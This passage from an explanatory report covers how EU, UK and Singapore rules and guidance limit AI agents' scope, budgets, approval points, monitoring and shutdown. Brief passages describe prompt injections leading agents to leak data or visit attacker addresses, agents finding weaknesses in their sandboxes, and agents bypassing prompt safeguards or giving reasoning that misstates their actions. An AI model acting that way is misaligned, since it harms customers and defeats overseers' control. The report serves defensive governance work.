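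Baum and colleagues accept that supervising an agent while it runs has limits, and propose doing more of the oversight beforehand. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, processing dozens of items an hour. If the leader approved every message, the agent would be of little use. If she reviewed only overall patterns, she might find out too late that it had repeatedly declined a student's requests for supervision. They therefore propose that, before the agent starts, she set out rules, values and the conditions under which it should refer matters to her. Afterwards, she reads the records and revises those rules.

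The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated systems, which has five parts: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As automation increases, people can do less useful monitoring and need to put more effort into planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues would still let people intervene during a run. Their rules, set in advance, include tripwires and uncertainty thresholds that call in a person. They argue that this combination is compatible with Article 14.

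At the bank, the rules might list the types of loan the agent can decide on and require an employee to approve any loan above €20,000. They might also pause the agent if its refusal rate doubles in a day. Software can enforce these limits however fast the agent works. For irreversible actions, requiring approval before payment also works better than a stop button, because the agent cannot pay until the employee agrees.

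However, planning ahead also requires foresight, so it does not fully answer the objection. A bank cannot write a tripwire for a harmful event it did not foresee. Limits that allow only listed actions depend less on foresight than limits that forbid known dangers. For example, an agent that can pay only the applicant, and only up to the approved amount, cannot send money elsewhere, even if nobody foresaw why it might try.

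The proposal has other weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. A company could write an impressive set of rules and schedule regular inspections without changing what its agent does, which the paper calls "oversight theatre". The analysis covers one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves organisations, and groups of agents that negotiate with each other, to future work, although most deployers of high-risk agents will be organisations.

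Baum and colleagues also leave open whether setting such rules could count as a "substantial modification" that turns a deployer into a provider. A bank can reduce this risk by asking the provider which settings the original conformity assessment covered.

Some agents may be impossible to oversee adequately with current methods. Baum and colleagues argue that companies should delay deploying high-risk agents in that case, but do not claim that deployment would always violate Article 14. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, arguing that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

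### The draft European standard on human oversight

The Act gives little detail on how fast an overseer should be able to react or how a safe halt should work, but a European standard may supply some. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting standards for the Act at the Commission's request. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

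In January 2026, human oversight shared a draft with logging and transparency, according to Nannini and colleagues. It now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, while iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives that document's subject as logging alone. The German edition of the oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on several of the problems discussed above:

- the time within which a person has to react, and cases where intervention in real time is technically infeasible
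- reviewing events afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously
- measures that the deployer carries out, including their documentation and limits on the remaining risk
- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and for moving to a safe state
- testing for automation bias

The clause on infeasible intervention matters for agents because it shows that the drafters do not expect a person to always be able to step in. The clauses on deployers' measures could also make it harder for a provider to leave its customers to handle a serious risk with only a vague instruction to supervise the agent.

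DIN published the draft oversight standard on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026, and they allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote. As of December 2026, the oversight standard is still a draft, so its wording may change and following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

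Even the final standard would be mainly for providers. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing, describes it as primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption of conformity would cover the design requirements in Article 14, not the deployer's duties in Article 26, so a bank could not use the agent's conformity with the standard to show that its overseers were competent. But it could ask a supplier which of the standard's measures the agent includes and which the bank would have to carry out.

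### What the Act requires on scope, budget and stopping

The four questions give different answers for each type of limit on a high-risk agent:

| Question | Scope | Budget | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The deployer | Nobody, unless the instructions set a limit | The provider supplies the means; the deployer suspends use |
| What does the rule limit? | Use outside the instructions | No general ceiling on money, computing, time or actions | Use that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
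| How can someone check? | Compare the agent's work and permissions with the instructions | Look for a limit in the instructions | Test the button and ask who can order a suspension |
| What follows from a breach? | A possible fine | Nothing, unless the instructions set a limit | A possible fine for whichever company failed in its duty |

The scope limit is legally binding, but the Act does not specify which tools or permissions an agent may have. If the instructions allow the lending agent to "manage loan accounts", the bank could give it broad powers without breaching the instructions. Narrower permissions would be the bank's choice, unless the provider specified them.

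The provisions closest to a budget limit require the instructions to state what computing resources the agent needs and the impact assessment to state how often the bank intends to use it. Neither provision sets a maximum. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment at the Wall Street Journal's offices in which an AI agent running a vending machine lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These provisions would not have required a spending cap for that agent even if it had been high-risk.

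A provider could set a budget limit, such as a maximum of 200 loans a day, by including it in the instructions as an oversight measure. If Article 26(1) requires deployers to implement such measures, as the text suggests, the bank would be legally required to keep to the limit. The bank might not have that duty under Gardhouse and colleagues' reading.

Both companies must follow the stopping rule, but it applies only when someone judges that there may be a risk. Article 26(10) sets a more precise rule for police who use AI to identify a suspect from biometric data after the event, for example in recorded video. They must generally request authorisation from a judge or another competent authority within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. A bank could set a similarly clear rule for its lending agent, such as suspending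 it whenever logging stops, although the Act does not require one.

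## Meeting general laws that apply to agents without naming them

A shop's refund agent will probably never be high-risk under the EU AI Act, and the Act's oversight duties for a bank's lending agent don't start until December 2027. But both businesses must already comply with general laws on consumer protection, personal data or financial services. These laws set out what a business owes people, such as accurate information about their rights, and the business must work out which limits on its agent will meet those duties.

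Regulators in the United Kingdom, for example, rely mainly on existing law. The FCA, which regulates financial services, has said it does not plan extra regulations for AI and prefers principles to detailed rules.

### What four UK regulators expect

The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026 concerns personal AI agents, which act for a consumer, for example by comparing prices or booking a table. The DRCF's four members are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the ICO, now officially the Information Commission. They apply existing laws to these agents, including consumer, data protection, financial services and cyber security law. They add that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* takes this quotation from a press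 report.

Companies cannot avoid an existing duty by arguing that an AI agent chose its own steps. A shop that uses a customer service agent, for example, must still obey consumer and data protection laws.

On 16 November, the four regulators sent a joint letter about personal agents to the Chancellor, the ministers responsible for culture and business, and the Minister for AI, as the DRCF (2026) records. Companies cannot breach a letter to ministers, but the regulators used it to set out what they expect of companies. According to the two published accounts that KBY Technologies compares, a company launching a personal agent should:

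- meet its legal obligations before launch, and check whether it needs authorisation or registration
- assess the risks and put safeguards in place, especially against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations
- leave users in control, with a clear understanding of the risks specific to agents
- avoid undermining the resilience of the systems to which the agent connects

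The company should also assess later changes to the product against the same requirements. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent suppliers still have their own obligations to customers who act through an agent.

The regulators also complained in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). They want companies to talk to them before launch.

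Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. On the same day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must ensure consumers can easily control what an agent accesses and how autonomously it acts. This is close to a scope limit, except that the consumer sets it. The CMA did not specify which actions should need the consumer's approval.

### Responsibility for what an agent tells customers

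The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives more specific advice to businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. The CMA starts from the principle that a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The consumer law that the guidance explains is binding, but the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance itself is not legally binding.

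The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before deployment, monitor its work and fix problems quickly. It also advises them to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect the customers' decisions.

The CMA's guidance recommends human review but does not require approval of every refund. Its instruction to have "a human in the loop" could suggest that an employee must approve each of the agent's decisions. In the worked example on refunds, however, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews exchanges with customers, which can happen after the agent has replied.

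*Who Owns the Agent?* recounts a Canadian case from February 2024 that shows how a dispute might go. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own mistake. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision does not bind UK courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but an agent that wrongly promises a refund would raise much the same question about who is responsible.

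### How a refund agent comes to need limits

Suppose a British online shop accepts returns of unwanted goods within 30 days, which is longer than the 14 days after delivery that the law gives customers to cancel most online purchases. The shop's agent misreads the policy and tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat. She sends it back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund her.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading statements that are likely to change an average consumer's decisions, including whether to use a contractual right. The customer let the deadline pass because of what the agent told her. The shop may therefore have broken the law, although the Act does not require it to limit what an agent can promise.

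The shop could write the correct deadline into the agent's instructions and test it before launch. This would reduce errors, but the model might still make some. The shop could also have an employee review a sample of conversations, as the CMA advises, but a small sample can easily miss a rare error. If the agent has 2,000 conversations a day and gives a wrong deadline in one of every 200, it misleads ten customers a day. An employee who reads 50 random conversations at the end of each week, when the agent has already misled 70 customers, has about a 78% chance of finding none of the errors.

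A more reliable solution is to have the order system, not the model, calculate the deadline and insert it into the message. The shop can also block any promise of a refund until the refund system has confirmed that the customer qualifies, and send unclear cases to an employee. These are technically enforced scope limits, and the shop now has a strong legal reason to set them even though no law mentions them.

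The shop could instead have an employee approve every message about refunds, or bar the agent from discussing them. In practice, the shop needs some effective control to comply with consumer law, but it can choose which one.

The same law also restricts the limits the shop can set. If the agent refused all refunds above £100, it would wrongly refuse a customer who returned a faulty £300 coffee machine within a week, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets her reject the machine and get her money back. The agent can have a £100 limit only if larger claims go to an employee, and the shop needs enough employees to handle them. Once the shop agrees that it owes her a refund, it has at most 14 days to pay. The shop could also set a daily budget that pauses automatic payments, but customers would keep their rights while payments were paused.

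The shop also needs a way to stop the agent. The CMA tells businesses to act quickly when errors may break the law, and suggests refining the agent's prompts or workflows. But if the shop does not know why the agent gives wrong deadlines, it may have to switch off the refund function until it finds out. It would still have to find the customers the agent had already misled and put things right for them.

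Consumer law gives the shop much less reason to set a budget limit, because if the agent pays refunds that the shop does not owe, the customers gain and the shop bears the loss. A daily cap would still be sensible as a way to protect the shop's own money.

### Personal data and automated decisions

Data protection law comes closer to requiring a scope limit. Under the EU's GDPR and its UK version, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and must build data protection into the design of its systems. The refund agent needs to see a customer's order and payment, but probably not her date of birth or her complaints from five years ago. If the shop gives the agent access to the whole customer database because this is easier to set up, the shop risks breaking the law even if the agent never misuses the data.

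Like the CMA, the law firm Lewis Silkin compares agents to employees. Its *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) advises that agents should work on a need-to-know basis. The article comments on the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), which the four regulators wrote to encourage debate rather than to set policy. Lewis Silkin also concludes from the DRCF paper that businesses should define when an agent must defer to a person, and that a person's involvement in significant decisions must be more than a formality.

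Article 22 of the EU's GDPR sets separate rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal effect on someone, or affect them similarly significantly. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a refund for a £40 kettle would probably not be significant enough, but the rule clearly covers an agent that refuses loans.

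The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The two sets of rules now differ in their starting point:

| Question | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| May an agent make a significant decision alone? | Only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Generally yes, with safeguards |
| What about sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity? | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with safeguards | Only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent |
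| What can the person usually demand? | To have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision | The same, and information about the decision |

A bank cannot avoid these rules just by having an employee click "approve". The UK rules treat a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same could be true of an agent that only recommends refusing a loan, if the bank's staff almost always follow its recommendations.

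A customer who asks for human intervention must be able to reach someone who can reconsider the case and change the outcome, so the bank needs a record of how the agent reached its decision and an employee with the authority to overrule it. Neither set of rules requires a general stop button or human approval before each decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so deployers in the EU should check the current text.

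### When a financial agent needs authorisation

In the UK, a company needs FCA authorisation before it carries out certain financial activities. On 24 November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A company may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities require it.

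*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may need authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for instance by moving money or arranging a loan. This is a helpful first test, but it is too simple because an agent can give advice without moving money.

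A budgeting agent that shows a customer how much she spent on food last month is probably only giving information. If it tells her which investment to buy, it may be giving financial advice. If it then buys the investment with her money, the company also has to check whether making the purchase is a regulated activity. To stay outside these rules, a company could deny its agent access to payment tools, but it would also have to control what the agent recommends.

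The FCA warns that some products will need authorisation at launch and that others may need it later as they change. Before connecting a new tool to its agent, a company should therefore check again whether it needs authorisation.

Authorised firms remain responsible for an agent that another company built, and so do their senior managers. According to Albu, the FCA expects a firm to show that it understands:

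- how much autonomy the agent has
- what risks the agent creates
- which controls it needs to manage those risks in real time and under stress

The FCA had already told reporters in December 2025 that it would use its existing rules to hold bosses responsible (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). One of those rules is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. A bank that lets an agent move customers' savings can foresee that the agent will sometimes choose the wrong account or amount. The duty does not specify a maximum transfer, but a bank that sets no limit would need to explain how else it prevents large losses.

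*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA, while outlining good and poor practice, also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and from firms' tests. These examples are not rules with fixed limits.

Banks must also prepare for agents that belong to their customers. For example, a customer might allow her shopping agent to spend £200 on groceries, and the agent might order a £900 television. The bank can enforce the £200 limit only if someone has told it about the limit. The FCA asks firms to work out how they would recognise that an agent is giving the instruction, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all, and what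 they might be liable for if they do.

### The NCSC's advice on autonomy and shutdown

The most specific UK advice on limiting agents is the interim guidance published in August 2026 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security body. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes it in detail. The guidance creates no legal duty, despite the word "rules" in that title, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

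The NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, from only making suggestions that a person acts on to acting entirely alone. The more freely the agent acts, the stronger the controls around it should be. The NCSC warns against relying on the safety features inside the model, because people can bypass them.

Instead, it recommends running the agent in a sandbox, a contained environment that controls what the agent can reach. It distinguishes four levels of network access:

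1. unrestricted access to the internet
2. access only to an approved list of destinations
3. access only to the AI model's own service
4. no external access, with the model running inside the sandbox

The default should be to deny all access and then allow what the task requires. The shop's refund agent might need level 2 to reach the payment company's service. At level 1, a prompt injection could lead the agent to send other customers' details to an outside web address. Heaton points out that even an agent with read-only access can do this by putting the data into the address of a page it visits.

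Each agent should also have its own account, with permissions that cover only its task and preferably expire soon. If something goes wrong, the organisation can tell which agent was responsible and switch off only that one. The NCSC recommends logging what agents do, putting a named person in charge of them and being able to shut them down quickly. For high-stakes work, it advises against relying on a single sandbox, because agents can find weaknesses in their own controls.

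The shop can ignore the NCSC's advice without breaking any law, but the advice may still matter after an incident. The UK GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. If the refund agent leaked customers' addresses, the ICO could ask why the shop had given the agent unrestricted internet access against the NCSC's advice. The shop would need to show that its other measures were appropriate to the risk.

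### Penalties and enforcement so far

For a UK deployer, the four questions have these answers:

| | Who owes the duty? | What does the rule limit? | How can someone check? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | A business dealing with consumers | Misleading statements and other unfair treatment | Compare the agent's messages with customers' rights | A fine of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly compensation |
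| Data protection law | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Access to personal data and significant automated decisions | Compare the agent's permissions with its task, and ask who can reverse a decision | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Financial regulation | The firm and its senior managers | Activities without authorisation and foreseeable harm to customers | Ask the firm to explain the agent's autonomy, risks and controls | A fine with no fixed maximum; acting without authorisation can be a crime |
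| NCSC guidance | Nobody | Network access, permissions and autonomy | Find the agent's network level and test the shutdown | Nothing |

Where the table gives two figures for a fine, the higher one is the maximum. A shop with a worldwide turnover of £50 million could face a fine of up to £5 million under consumer law and up to £17.5 million under data protection law. The EU's GDPR has a similar maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The CMA can decide whether a business has broken consumer law and fine it without first going to court.

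The CMA has used these powers mostly on other matters. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that it has opened 20 investigations and has imposed fines of more than £11.8 million since April 2026. The only case in her section on AI concerns how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to their plans, including the addition of its AI assistant Copilot, and not anything an agent did.

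The CMA approached Meta before any investigation and spent several weeks discussing Muse with the company ahead of its UK launch. Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not announce that Meta had broken the law. It is still talking to the company and plans to review how Muse works in practice. KBY Technologies expects the first real enforcement over agents to come from data protection law instead.

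## Setting limits and approval points with Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework offers a method for choosing an agent's limits, whereas UK regulators mostly leave businesses to work out which limits their agents need. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched the first version in Davos in January 2026. Its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance that recommends ways to reduce risk. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies and describes how some of them limit their own agents.

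Deployers can use the framework as a procedure in which they score the use case, restrict the agent's tools and autonomy, give it an identity, choose approval points, test it, roll it out in stages, then monitor it and be ready to stop it. IMDA expects organisations to repeat these steps. If monitoring finds a fault, they should return to the risk assessment and perhaps tighten the limits.

### Scoring the use case

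IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on the kind of work, the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether someone can reverse its actions. Errors become more likely as the agent gains autonomy, as its task gets more complex, and as it processes more outside material, which may contain malicious instructions.

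Two of these factors count against a shop's refund agent, because it reads messages from strangers and sends out money the shop may not get back, but each sum is small. The framework gives no points or weights, so two shops could rate the same agent differently. It also warns that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent does.

Dayos, an automation company with its headquarters in Singapore, built a simple scoring system when it replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. It asked three questions about every type of ticket: how bad would an error be, can someone undo it, and could a person realistically review each step? According to IMDA's case study, the answers put each type of ticket into one of three tiers:

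| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms its proposal |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

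For every 1,000 tickets, engineers therefore approve about 300 fixes and handle about 100 tickets without the agent. No engineer sees the other 600 before the agent acts, but a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly.

Dayos reasons that its staff can correct any error in the first tier without lasting damage. This is convincing for a question about a ticket's status, but less so for a password reset. If the agent resets a password for an attacker posing as an employee, Dayos can change the password again, but the attacker may already have read the employee's files. Asking the user to confirm the reset would not help, since the user is the attacker. A company that copies the tiers should ask whether an action can be reversed and what harm it could do before then.

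### Restricting tools, autonomy and impact

After scoring the use case, the organisation decides what the agent can access. IMDA suggests giving it only the tools and data its task requires. For routine work, the organisation can also make the agent follow a fixed procedure. The organisation should also be able to take a faulty agent offline and contain the damage, for example by running the agent's code in an isolated environment.

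Singapore's framework has no separate advice on setting a budget, though it mentions limits on how often an agent may call a tool and approval for payments above a set amount. A deployer that follows it closely could still forget to cap its agent's total spending.

The framework recommends applying limits through software controls rather than instructions in a prompt. In a May 2026 case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people operate through chat apps, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards in a prompt. Different users also tend to write these safeguards differently. If the refund agent doesn't need to change prices, the shop should withhold the price-changing tool. If the agent must look up an order before paying a refund, the shop should build that sequence into the software.

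Some risks are hard to express as a fixed rule. For example, no list of banned words will catch every abusive message, so a second model that checks the first one's output may work better. IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

Software limits can also allow more than they appear to. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, lets developers permanently approve a type of command. After a developer approves a command that fetches documentation from a website, a later command might begin the same way but then write an unexpected file to the developer's computer. CodeBuddy's monitoring can require fresh approval for that command, but a simpler tool that compared only the start of each command would allow it.

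Terminal 3's payroll agent has much stricter limits. The human resources director's credential sets the rates for compulsory contributions and the caps on expense claims, as well as the ceiling on each month's bank transfer. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside secure hardware, and the agent works with reference codes instead, so an attacker who took control of its prompt would find no salaries there.

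A wider margin above base salary makes the ceiling less protective. If the month's salaries came to $500,000 and the director allowed 5% on top, the ceiling alone would not stop a $25,000 overpayment. A ceiling on the total also cannot detect that one employee has received another's pay, so Terminal 3 needs its other checks for that.

Companies find it harder to limit agents that come with software they buy. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, confines such agents by default to the software they came with. An agent in a sales program, for example, could not act in the company's laboratory systems. MSD reasons that the supplier will have tested the agent in its own product but may not have tested it in combination with others.

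Stability Solutions, a blockchain company described in the framework, does not follow the framework's advice on minimum access for its internal agents. It runs 26 of them around the clock and gives them as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams. An error or attack that reached one of these agents could expose a great deal of that information. The company is far more cautious with an agent that answers questions from the public. It gives that agent a separate, selected set of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them.

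### Giving the agent an identity and limited authority

Like the NCSC, IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity. It adds that other systems should be able to verify the identity cryptographically, and that the organisation should link it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should keep a central register of these identities and their permissions so that it notices agents no longer in use. Records should also show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

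As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than that person has. An employee who may approve refunds up to €50 could not authorise an agent to refund €100. Permissions should also expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on.

The rule is harder to apply when an agent works for several people with different permissions, or starts other agents to help it. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle either case well. For example, if a finance director and a trainee use the same agent, it may show the trainee figures that only the director is allowed to see.

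City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test its internal agents for this kind of leak. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about information each account was not supposed to see. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

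### Choosing approval points

IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval in four situations:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

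Read literally, the second item covers every refund and email, and an agent that needed approval for each would save the shop little work. The shop has to decide which irreversible actions matter enough to need approval. It might let the agent issue small refunds and send larger ones to a manager, as Dayos did with its tickets.

CodeBuddy doesn't need approval to read a file. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Users can loosen these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that handles passwords or customer data.

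An approval request should be short and make the risk clear, because a manager who receives three pages of logs will probably not read them. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language. For a complex task, editing the agent's plan may work better than accepting or rejecting it. IMDA also suggests asking people for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action.

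A company must also decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. The framework advises denying the action by default when the approval system fails, for example because the supervisor is unreachable or the agent attempts a new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy. If the shop's manager is ill, a €300 refund should wait. If the software treated an hour's silence as consent, the refund would go through without anyone approving it.

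Denial can also cause problems. The customer may have a legal right to her money within a fixed time, so the shop needs a second approver. Refusing the next step may also leave a task half done, as may using the EU AI Act's stop button on a lending agent. An approval point is usually safest before the first step that the company cannot undo.

### Detecting careless approval

People who approve many requests can stop reading them because of fatigue or automation bias. IMDA recommends monitoring the override rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that people reject or change, and the time people take to respond. A low override rate may mean that people are approving everything, and a short response time may mean that they are not reading the requests.

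Both figures need interpretation. Suppose a shop's manager reviews 400 refund requests a month and the agent is wrong about 2% of them. A careful manager would reject about eight. Zero rejections should worry the shop, although it's possible that the agent made no mistakes that month. Fast responses are also ambiguous, because the short, clear requests that IMDA recommends take less time to answer. Five seconds may be enough to check an amount against an order, but not to examine photographs of a broken kettle.

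The framework also proposes using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This could identify a reviewer who approves everything, but if the rest of the team has grown careless, it could equally identify a reviewer who still reads the requests.

IMDA's warning about careless approval is plausible, but it gives no threshold for either figure and no measurements of how often people approve agents' requests carelessly. None of its case studies reports an approval or override rate. Deployers therefore have no normal rate to compare themselves with and have to collect their own figures from the first day.

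A more direct test, which the framework does not list, is to mix in requests known to be wrong. The shop could create 20 refund requests for orders that never existed, make sure the payment software would block them, and count how many the manager approved. If the manager approved 15, the approval point would give the shop very little protection, even if the other figures looked good.

Companies can also reduce the number of approval requests. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that its programmers had too many commands to approve. It let them run their coding agents in sandboxes, where the agents can carry out some commands without approval. This lets people focus on actions outside the sandbox, as long as the sandbox contains the agents.

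Reviewers also need to know enough to spot a mistake. IMDA points out that someone using an agent to write software may be unable to judge the code. It warns reviewers against relying on the agent's written reasoning, which may not accurately explain what the agent did. At X0PA, a recruitment software company, recruiters approve the shortlist and the final choice of candidate. They learn beforehand about typical errors, such as misreading an unconventional career.

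### Testing and rolling out in stages

Deployers should test an agent's limits before it starts work. IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes its task, chooses the right tools, follows company policy and asks for approval when it should. Testers should examine every step, because an agent can reach the right answer after opening files it had no reason to open. The OpenClaw case study recommends attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions stop them.

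Google and three Singapore government bodies ran such tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one test, the agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed it had to include everything it had received. In another test, the agent had to talk to outside chatbots, some of which gave it malicious instructions. It sometimes followed these instructions and went to arbitrary web addresses. One way to prevent this would be to restrict the agent to a list of permitted websites.

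An agent may respond differently to the same input, so IMDA advises running each test several times and varying the conditions. It does not specify how many runs are enough. If a refund agent handles 300 realistic test conversations without an error, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. On a day with 2,000 conversations, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 20 errors.

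That is a good reason to start small. The framework suggests initially restricting who can use the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech did all three when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, the agents could not connect to external tool servers, and they could be used only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved servers. It is now starting to extend the agents to programmers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

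Later changes also need review. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to a prompt and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. But the framework also warns that small changes can have large effects, so deployers should apply this distinction carefully. For example, if a prompt includes the refund deadline, changing that one number could mislead every customer.

### Monitoring and stopping the agent

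Once the agent is running, its deployer should log what it does and ensure that nobody can delete the record of a failure. The deployer should also set alerts for events such as an attempt to open a forbidden file or too many calls to one tool within a certain time. Agents produce more log entries than anyone can read, so IMDA advises giving priority to high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. Statistical methods or other agents can look for unusual behaviour that fixed thresholds would miss.

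The response to an alert depends on its severity. A person can review a minor alert at a scheduled time. For a more serious alert, the system may halt the agent until someone investigates. A catastrophic malfunction, or an attack that gives someone else control, may require terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

In the shop, a small increase in average conversation length might wait for the weekly review. If fifty refunds go to one bank account within an hour, the shop should pause payments immediately. If an outsider has gained control of the agent, the shop should shut it down, cancel its credentials and have employees process refunds. The framework leaves deployers to decide which events belong at each level, and they should do so before the first alert arrives.

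A fallback works only if people can still do the agent's tasks. IMDA warns that employees may lose basic skills as agents take over routine work, and that a company may then be unable to keep operating when its agent fails. A shop whose staff never process refunds by hand, for example, may hesitate to stop its refund agent even when the agent should be stopped.

Cyber Sierra has a more precise stopping rule for its questionnaire agent. The system ends the run if the agent has not passed two tests after three attempts. In one test, a second model checks whether the answers address the questions and agree with the evidence. The other test scores qualities such as relevance. According to the case study, the agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at one financial institution. The case study does not report how often the system ends runs this way, so readers cannot tell whether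 a limit of three attempts is strict or generous.

The payments company Ant International has been trialling a similar rule. Its agents' workflows end after a set number of failed checks, and the user receives a notice about the retries. Such rules suit work that software can check. They would be less useful for the refund agent, whose tone with an upset customer is hard to score.

Dayos's tiers, Terminal 3's ceiling and Cyber Sierra's three attempts are the companies' own choices. IMDA presents them as examples of how to apply its advice, and another company could follow the framework with two tiers, no payroll ceiling and ten attempts.

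### How strongly the framework words its advice

IMDA's wording fits a voluntary text. It calls the framework a "living document" of emerging best practices and invites companies to suggest changes. One sentence in the summary says that humans "must remain accountable", but it refers to no law. The recommendations themselves are not equally firm:

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Limits on tools, autonomy and impact | "should consider defining" |
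| Approval points | "should define" |
| Keeping human oversight effective | "should implement measures" |
| Testing before deployment | "should test" |
| Gradual rollout | "should consider" |
| Monitoring | "should continuously monitor and log" |

The framework words its advice on approval points more firmly than its advice on limiting tools. But the difference is smaller than the table suggests, because the chapters on oversight and technical controls open by listing approval, testing and monitoring among the things organisations "should consider". The framework does not define "should", whereas the UK's ICO defines it for its own guidance.

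A contract clause that requires a manager to approve payments above a stated amount, or requires a shutdown within a stated time, is easier to check than a promise to follow the framework.

### The Cyber Security Agency's addendum

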